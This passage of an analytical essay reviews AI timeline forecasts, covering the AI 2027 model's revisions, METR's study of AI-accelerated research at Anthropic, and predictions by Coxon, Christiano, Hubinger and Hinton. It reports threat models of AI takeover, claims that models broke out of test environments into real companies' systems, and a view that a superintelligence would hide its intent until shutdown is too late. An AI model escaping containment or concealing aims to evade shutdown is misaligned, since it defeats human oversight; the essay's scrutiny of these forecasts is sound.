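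The most general objection, which would apply to any model of this kind, is that METR's eleven data points are too few to determine the curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well, one reaching an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale. Their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

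Six months later the authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Fixing one bug titotal found delayed the median date by nine months. With all the corrections, the median from the time-horizon method and Lifland's estimates moved from August 2027 to November 2029, or from 28 to 55 months after the scenario's publication. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

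The authors still rejected most of the critique. They thought they should have given accelerating growth even more weight. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, by their definition, an infinite time horizon, and it can reach that with finite computing power only if growth accelerates. They also argued that very long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project is close to managing one twice as long. These arguments support acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it had begun at a horizon of 15 minutes or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the forecast date depended on both.

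titotal and Lifland also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal had seen people base life decisions on *AI 2027* and thought the model far too weak for that. Lifland replied that people can't avoid acting on some guess about AGI. Someone who starts law school, for example, implicitly assumes that it won't arrive before the degree pays off. Lifland would rather combine a flawed model with intuition than use intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but a weaker defence of showing the public precise-looking curves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title.

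### Later dates, then earlier ones

The team released a new model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that it put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could handle all the coding. They also adopted a new milestone, the Automated Coder, which is AI good enough that the leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

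Within about three months, both had moved their forecasts much of the way back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. METR's revised time-horizon measurements showed faster growth, and recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up the pace. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

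Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift. METR's measurements therefore account for part of the April revision, but a sizeable part came from his impression of a single model.

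The team also gave some weight to lab researchers' views, because several researchers they respected still expected automated AI research even sooner, and said so both privately and publicly. But the team didn't rely on these views much, since many other researchers expected it to take longer. By then, Kokotajlo knew of opinion inside the labs only second-hand.

### The August 2026 uplift model

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they introduced two other methods and said they preferred the one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or team's work. A programmer who gets through twice as much work with AI's help has an uplift of 2, while an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

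The simplest version of this method assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2 for programmers at the leading labs, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

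Each of the three estimates is uncertain, but they don't affect the date equally. Replacing one at a time with another figure that the authors discussed gives:

| Estimate changed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
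| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic staff reported | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The uplift that an Automated Coder needs, which nobody can observe yet, affects the forecast date least. The date depends far more on how much AI helps programmers today, and the evidence on this conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

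The doubling time also came from staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The second survey covered an unusually strong model, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. The surveys weren't closely comparable, because the first used the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second used a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, felt growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

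The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading lab's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed how much a lab would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Because they expected revenue growth to slow, their median estimate of its current rate was five- to sevenfold a year rather than tenfold.

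All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the numbers for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured figures that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he settled on his estimates. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

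The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, and each author adjusted the results using their own judgement. Kokotajlo's final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Lifland's was January 2030, and he thought there was a 10% chance that the milestone would not arrive by October 2070.

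The authors also clarified what they were predicting. From August on, their dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. They had previously left this vague, and had not all made the same assumption. If a law or treaty delayed AI past those dates, that would not count against the new forecasts.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many predictions specific enough to check against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures of progress were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace held, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they expected it to run from mid-2028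 to mid-2030.

The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Uplift was also well behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

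Their grade for time horizons depended on which forecast they used. Horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error. They averaged the results by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure.

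In August they raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. They used new data but also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo used 75%. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, so he brought his own forecast forward by a month.

The biggest numerical miss was on public attention to AI. The survey the authors had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but forecasters who replace a measure after an unfavorable result give themselves more chances to be right.

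AI 2027 has China's leaders consolidating the country's AI projects and giving priority to computing power by mid-2026. Kokotajlo and his coauthors, who say they aren't experts on China, saw no sign of this. However, Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months they had predicted. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not achieved the level of security that OpenBrain has by that point in the story. Like Aschenbrenner, they forecast the technology more accurately than the government's response to it.

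### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months after the August update, METR published a study of Anthropic that changed the authors' minds. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

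In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this figure with their August forecasts. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November.

The probability was so low because a large speedup in coding normally produces a much smaller speedup in overall AI progress. Programmers who work twice as fast still have to decide which experiments to run, and they face the same shortage of computing power that Aschenbrenner described. Faster research mainly improves algorithms and does little in the short term to increase the supply of chips. As a rough guide, the original *AI 2027* model averaged the speed of algorithmic progress with a fixed speed of 1 for computing power, so algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast. In August Kokotajlo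 thought AI only doubled the speed of coding, and very few of the combinations of estimates he considered plausible would have made overall progress 1.7 times as fast three months later.

The authors turned to another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is AI that a lab would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimated its date in several ways:

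| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift in software research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
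| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

After considering these results, all the authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless labs or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. The same update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

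The last method in the table, which produces the earliest date, runs the August model and discards every simulated future in which AI had sped up progress by much less or much more than METR estimated. For Kokotajlo, only a few per cent of the futures fit. A match that rare may mean that the model has the wrong structure, in which case the few remaining futures may be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

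They also calculated that a 1.7-times speedup was five months ahead of the scenario, although in August they had judged reality to be slower than it. The August grade covered many things, including revenue and computing power, while the November comparison covered only how much AI was speeding up AI research and depended on METR's estimate. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's figure for the total speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, 凤凰网 reported. If the true figure is close to 1.1, there is little speedup for the August model to explain, and the case for moving the date is much weaker.

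### Responsive to evidence, or too loose?

Over eleven months the two main forecasters changed their minds as follows:

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

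One can read these revisions as good forecasting practice. Kokotajlo and his coauthors paid critics who found bugs in their model, then corrected it. Their next model gave later dates, even though they were well known for a scenario set in 2027. When AI improved faster than they expected, they moved their dates forward again. They explained each change with numbers that readers can dispute. They also published the under-4% figure, even though it embarrassed them. A model compatible with any outcome couldn't have produced that figure, because no result would have surprised them.

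However, the model leaves its users a lot of freedom. In August Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and evidence, but their medians were more than two years apart because they chose different estimates and adjustments. The authors have changed which measurements the model uses, what level they must reach, and which predictions count towards the score for *AI 2027*. Each change had a reasonable justification, but with so many choices a forecaster could easily justify a date they already believed. This is close to titotal's point that sparse data can support very different curves. Kokotajlo's median has never been later than about the end of the decade, and he chose 2027 before the published model existed.

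Lifland's November revision suggests that his model does not tightly constrain the answer. In August he gave about even odds that the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2030. Twelve weeks later he thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. If METR is right, the revision was a sensible response to surprising evidence, but his August forecast was still a poor guide to what he would believe by winter.

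On balance, the record gives more reason to trust the authors' honesty than the precision of their dates. They respond to evidence, and others can catch their mistakes only because they publish their numbers. But a single study moved a forecast by years, so readers who want to know whether 2027 is realistic would do better to examine METR's estimate before the model's curves. The filtered model can be tested soon, because it gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027.

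## Warnings that AI research will soon run without people

Like the AI Futures Project, several other former employees give dates or odds for automated AI research, or for the loss of control that might follow, rather than for AGI. They fear that AI will design and train its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and overtake people before anybody has worked out how to control it.

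In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguished the time until each of four successive events: AI takes over AI research, human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return), AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. Someone can accept that the first will happen and doubt the rest. The point of no return is the hardest to check, because it could pass without anyone noticing.

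### Jacob Coxon's own forecasts

In his most quoted line, Coxon says that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave his own forecast in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, saying that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The newspaper published its story 18 minutes before he posted the thread announcing his resignation, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

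On 11 September, Coxon gave a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years unless AI companies get things in check, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026). On 5 October, he told the New York City Council that, on the current path, people had a more than 50% chance of losing control of AI, which could lead to extinction. *“AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a Chinese news report by 高, covered the hearing.

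The two figures are compatible only if Coxon thinks people would usually survive for some time after losing control. If he expects that loss within ten years, as his remark about 2027 suggests, a 10% chance of extinction in that period means that people would still be alive at the end of it in at least four out of five cases where they lose control. Otherwise, he must expect people to keep control for longer than the 2027 remark implies, or he became more worried in the three weeks between the two statements. The comparison depends heavily on what he counts as losing control.

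His testimony to the council contained more first-hand evidence than his thread. He said that in his last job he had, in a sense, been trying to automate himself, and that AI now wrote most of the code, which people checked less carefully than before. He expected the next year's models to be very capable and thought AI was close to being able to do research that people had been doing.

A pretraining researcher is well placed to know how much code AI writes and how closely colleagues read it, but writing code is only one part of research. Coxon based his warning about loss of control on a more general argument. He said companies grow AI systems more than they build them, so they don't understand what drives the systems and can't fully control any of them. That is a reason to worry about superintelligence whenever it arrives, so it doesn't support 2027 over any other date.

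### What current staff confirmed

People inside the labs had mostly stayed silent about resignations like Coxon's, according to paddo. This time, current staff replied publicly within hours. Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger is the person responsible for that work, as Stanciuc pointed out, so his statement about the plan is much better evidence than his extinction odds, which are a personal estimate.

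Hubinger also considered the risk from current models "low", according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). His 10% figure therefore mostly concerns models that nobody has built yet and depends on when they arrive. His ten-year period ends in 2036, while the belief Coxon described concerns the end of this decade.

People outside AI labs also give figures like Hubinger's. Nolan compared his estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because the survey set no deadline.

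Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only methods that could "nudge" it towards better behaviour. He cited recent cases in which models from several developers had broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced a post by Anna Wang, an Anthropic employee who had previously worked at Google DeepMind, in which she called Coxon's view common among her peers.

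Staff at OpenAI were less definite. Jason Wolfe didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, but he called the pace "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would need luck to avoid the ways AI could go badly. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, had written hours before Coxon's thread that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. He was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

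The clearest disagreement was about what to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon had written that the situation might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had called for the labs to pace themselves but ruled out a halt to training or technical progress. Coxon had described this position in his thread, writing that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first.

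These replies are good evidence that many lab staff share Coxon's fear. Will DePue, a former colleague, also described him as a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). But Hubinger, Marks and Wang were answering the thread, and they confirmed the danger and the lack of a plan. Their replies shouldn't be taken as support for the 2027 date, which Coxon gave in a newspaper interview.

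### Jerry Tworek's two years

In August 2026, Tworek, who led the work on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, made the narrower forecast that people would stop mattering to AI research in about two years, around August 2028. This does not imply that AI will escape human control.

The date fits his January forecast that AGI was likely by 2029, since automated research would come slightly before AGI. It fits less easily with his complaint, also from January, that current models can't learn from failure. Researchers spend much of their time on experiments that fail, and they choose better ones as a result. An AI agent can partly make up for this by writing notes and reading them later. If notes aren't enough, people will matter to AI research until somebody invents a model that keeps learning while it works.

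If Tworek still holds his January view, his two-year forecast must include time for that invention. Trends in existing models would be a poor guide to whether he is right, because those models use the design he considers inadequate.

### Paul Christiano's one-in-three chance

Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI until January 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later worked on AI safety for the US government and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He recently joined OpenAI's board, so he is no longer only a former employee. In November 2026 he gave three days of talks, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, called his Hinton lectures. That month he also gave a long interview as a private citizen, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

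He told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development stays on its current trajectory. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of controlling or competing with. He put the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity within the year closer to 10% than 1%. He thought the risk was significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed, without precautions that slow them down significantly.

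If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, his estimates of a one in three chance of superintelligence at full speed and a takeover risk above 10% imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover before the year is out in more than 30% of the cases where it is built. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster from pressing ahead as fast as possible, a figure not limited to one year.

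Christiano, like Aschenbrenner, starts from a feedback loop in which AI does more and more of the research on its successors. He expects that people would probably lose the ability to control what they are producing at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion, and he isn't optimistic that they would have solved alignment by then. Fixing the ways models cheat on their training tasks and building better automated graders should help for the next few generations, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will work out a solution during the explosion.

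Christiano doubts that the labs could stop when things look dangerous, because their methods of assessing risk may not detect the danger in time and their security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful model and held it back, somebody might steal the model or the techniques for making it. China could then end up with the same system, and the American labs would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He therefore wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their models and research secrets.

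According to Mowshowitz, this is remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, apart from the timing. In October 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2030. The milestones differ, but that forecast is hard to reconcile with a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, so he has presumably shortened his timeline a great deal.

Mowshowitz presents the new forecast and the AI Futures Project's November revision as two prominent reactions to METR's study of Anthropic. The two forecasts therefore give each other less independent support than they seem to.

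Mowshowitz is more cautious than either. He thinks an AI that can fully automate AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and that losing control of the future that year is realistic but unlikely. He argues that when progress is exponential, small errors about how quickly it is accelerating become large errors in the predicted date. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and he criticizes them for reacting so strongly to METR when the labs had been describing their internal pace for months.

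Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated Kokotajlo later in November, is more sceptical. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If his 20% is spread evenly over the period, the chance in the first year is about a tenth, compared with Christiano's third. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that this sort of gap matters less than it seems, because a 20% chance of such an upheaval is enough to require a plan.

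### What would count against them

Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argued that a credible forecast should state its assumptions and the observations that would change it. He also pointed out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is very different from predicting that somebody deploys them, that they defeat every safeguard, and that they then wipe out humanity. The forecasts above stop at different points along this path:

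| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tworek | People stop mattering to AI research | About August 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three by November 2027, if development does not slow |
| Christiano | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | Nearer 10% than 1% by November 2027 |
| Coxon | AI is out of control | "Could" happen by the end of 2027 |
| Coxon | People lose control of AI | More than 50% on the current path |
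| Coxon | Human extinction | 10% within ten years, if companies don't get things in check |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | More than 10% within ten years |

Tworek's forecast is probably the easiest to test. If labs are still competing to hire human researchers in late 2028, people will still matter to AI research, regardless of what the companies say about automation.

Christiano's forecast is harder to refute because he gives superintelligence only a 33% chance of arriving in the year to November 2027. If a sceptic gives it 5% and it doesn't arrive, Christiano will have given that outcome a 67% chance and the sceptic 95%, so someone who had trusted them equally should then favour the sceptic by only about 59 to 41. If superintelligence does arrive, that person should favour Christiano by about 87 to 13.

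His condition also makes the test less clear. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and then resumed under tighter controls. If there are a few more pauses like that, or if Anthropic makes a serious attempt to pace itself, it will be debatable whether development slowed.

Coxon's remark about 2027 is the hardest to check. Coxon said only "could", so the remark is consistent with nothing happening, and a 2028 without incident wouldn't prove that people were still in control. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who put the chance of an AI takeover at about a third, told the New York council that a superintelligent system would probably wait to act until it was too late to shut it down. The earlier steps are more useful to check. If people are still choosing the experiments and interpreting the results at the end of 2027,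 Coxon was wrong about how close research was to running itself. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan can be checked sooner, since the company could publish one and let outsiders look for flaws in it.

Even Erdil, a sceptic, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop. He also expects it to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by then.

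## Geoffrey Hinton and others who gave wide ranges or later dates

Some of the best-known people to leave a frontier lab, including Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, expect AGI later than Coxon or Kokotajlo do, or give ranges too wide to single out a year. Sutskever was Hinton's student, and Karpathy took up deep learning because he happened to be near Hinton at the University of Toronto, but the three disagree about how well today's AI learns.

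### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton was 75 when he left Google, where he had overseen the research team in Toronto for ten years. He wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about Google's business. According to Fast Company Middle East, he explained to MIT Technology Review that he couldn't do so while he was on the company's payroll. When the New York Times broke the news on 1 May 2023, he thought its story implied that he had left to criticize the company. He corrected this the same day in a post, reproduced in full in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), writing that Google "has acted very responsibly". He also had good things to say about Google, and thought people would find them more credible once it had stopped paying him.

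Hinton's resignation was quite unlike Coxon's. He accused nobody and didn't say that Google had discovered anything alarming. He based his forecast on arguments about how brains and computers learn, which other specialists could assess without access to Google's research.

### From 30 to 50 years to 5 to 20

Hinton had expected AI smarter than people to be "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The MilSource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023) quotes him saying that he obviously no longer thought so. Within days of leaving Google, he posted that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and said he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking humans.

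Counted from May 2023, the new range runs from 2028 to 2043. Its latest date is ten years before the earliest date in the old range, which is a large change. But Hinton didn't say how likely he thought AGI was to arrive within the new range. His caveat suggests that he was closer to 50% sure than 90%. A forecaster who is 50% sure should miss half the time, so AGI in 2027 or 2050 would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

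Hinton told the New York Times to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". In 2018 OpenAI's best language model was the first GPT, which struggled to write a coherent page. By 2023 it was GPT-4. An equal advance over the next five years would end in 2028, at the early end of his range, though he never said he chose the number this way.

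### What changed his mind

For years Hinton believed neural networks were inferior to the brain, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By early 2023 he thought digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and just hadn't reached the same scale, according to *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026).

One reason was that digital copies of a neural network can share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its simulated neurons. A company can run a thousand copies with identical weights, give each one different data, and calculate how each copy's weights should change. It then applies the average of those changes to every copy, so each one benefits from all thousand sets of data.

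People can't do this because every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. They have to put what they know into words, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can exchange a trillion numbers at a time, at least ten billion times as much. That ratio exaggerates the advantage, because most of the numbers add little new information and a good sentence can convey a whole idea, but the advantage is still very large.

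Hinton came to this view in his last years at Google, while studying how neural networks might learn on analogue hardware. Such hardware could use far less electricity than digital computers; the brain runs on about 20 watts. But no two analogue devices behave exactly alike, so a network's knowledge would be lost when its hardware failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation" in a December 2022 paper. The comparison persuaded him that digital computers' ability to share knowledge was worth the extra electricity.

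This is a good argument that AI can eventually know more than any person, but it is much weaker evidence of when that will happen. Companies had trained networks by combining updates from many copies for about a decade before 2023, so only Hinton's view of the technique's importance was new.

Hinton also came to suspect that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, learns better than the brain does. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce it. Hinton had helped popularize the method in 1986 but had long assumed that the brain used something better. He now pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had at most about a trillion and yet contained far more facts than any person knows. Backpropagation therefore seemed to store much more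 knowledge in each connection.

However, the brain and a language model solve different problems. Someone who lives to 80 has about 40,000 brain connections for every second of life, so the brain has to make the most of limited experience. Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight, so it had to fit a lot of experience into relatively few weights. Backpropagation may be better at storing knowledge while the brain remains better at learning from a few examples. Hinton answers that a trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples, and that adults learn quickly only because they have years of experience.

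His remaining reason was that models showed understanding he hadn't expected, such as reasoning through several steps and explaining why a joke was funny. This reason bears most directly on the date because it concerns how far AI had already come. It is also the hardest to measure, since people disagree about whether a good explanation of a joke shows understanding or skilful imitation of other explanations.

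### What he has said in 2026

Hinton has given several shorter periods in 2026, but most aren't forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In late May he predicted at a summit in New York that AI would surpass human intelligence in his lifetime, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported. He was 78, so the prediction implies a shorter period than it would from a younger researcher.

In September, after a closed meeting at the US Capitol, he said that "one year maybe" remained to set limits on AI, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In a podcast interview on 6 October, he said there might be one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety measures. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, he was worried that models were improving quickly and had begun to help build their successors. These are deadlines for governments, and someone who expected AGI in 2030 could give the same ones, because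 laws take time to write and put into effect.

Hinton wants companies to have to show that an advanced model is safe before releasing it, much as drug makers must for new drugs. But he doesn't think AI development can be stopped, or that people should refuse to use AI. He uses it himself. He discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes. Huxiu estimated that the same work would take about a week without AI, though Hinton still had to choose the idea and interpret the results. This is first-hand evidence about automated research, but anyone with a subscription could gather it.

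Later in October, Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, according to *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026). Coxon had given the same figure a month earlier.

Hinton's own timeline seems to have shortened in November, when he heard Paul Christiano speak at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. Field (2026) reported in *‘Sock puppets’* that Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful one within 6 to 12 months. Before a meeting with European leaders in Dublin that week, Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than them within ten years, and that he found it frightening that Christiano was now saying it might happen in the next 18 months.

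Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, relayed these remarks from the Telegraph under a headline in which the professor warns that AI will kill us in three years. The article contains no such forecast from Hinton. Christiano had used a three-year period in Toronto, but he was describing the risk of a takeover, not predicting when everyone would die.

The middle of Hinton's 2023 range falls in late 2035, and ten years from November 2026 is late 2036, so his own estimate had changed little in three and a half years. He doesn't seem to have published a new range since the lectures. If he now expects superintelligence sooner, it is largely because of Christiano's forecast, so his agreement adds little independent support for that forecast.

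### His authority and the radiologists

Hinton has better credentials than almost anyone who forecasts AGI. He helped popularize backpropagation. In 2012 he, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023) describes as the backbone of modern computer vision. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. He kept working on neural networks through decades when most AI researchers thought they would lead nowhere.

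That record shows that he is good at judging which methods will work, but not that he can judge when they will. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, didn't entirely accept his warnings in 2023, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. Because the field's founders disagree, an outsider who wants to defer to them has to choose which one to follow.

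Hinton's best-known dated forecast failed. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives 2021 as the due date and marks the forecast as missed. The ten years ended in autumn 2026, and hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

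Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists shows that he can be far too confident, and that he treated one task as a whole occupation. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hospitals, insurers and regulators also have to accept software before it can replace anyone. Aschenbrenner's inference from AI passing exams to AI doing a job has the same weakness. Predictions of job losses based on Hinton's AGI range should therefore allow for a long delay.

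Hinton's radiology forecast was too early, but by his own later judgement, his forecast of 30 to 50 years was much too late. With one error in each direction, there is no good reason to move his 5-to-20-year range either way. The survival of radiology as a profession also doesn't settle whether software can read a scan as well as radiologists do. Only one of the ledger's five settled forecasts came true, but that isn't a fair comparison because its compilers deliberately collect the loudest predictions. Hinton seems to have learned something from the radiology forecast, which he had called "completely obvious". In 2023 he gave a range fifteen years wide and admitted that he might be wrong.

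### Sutskever on learning and generalization

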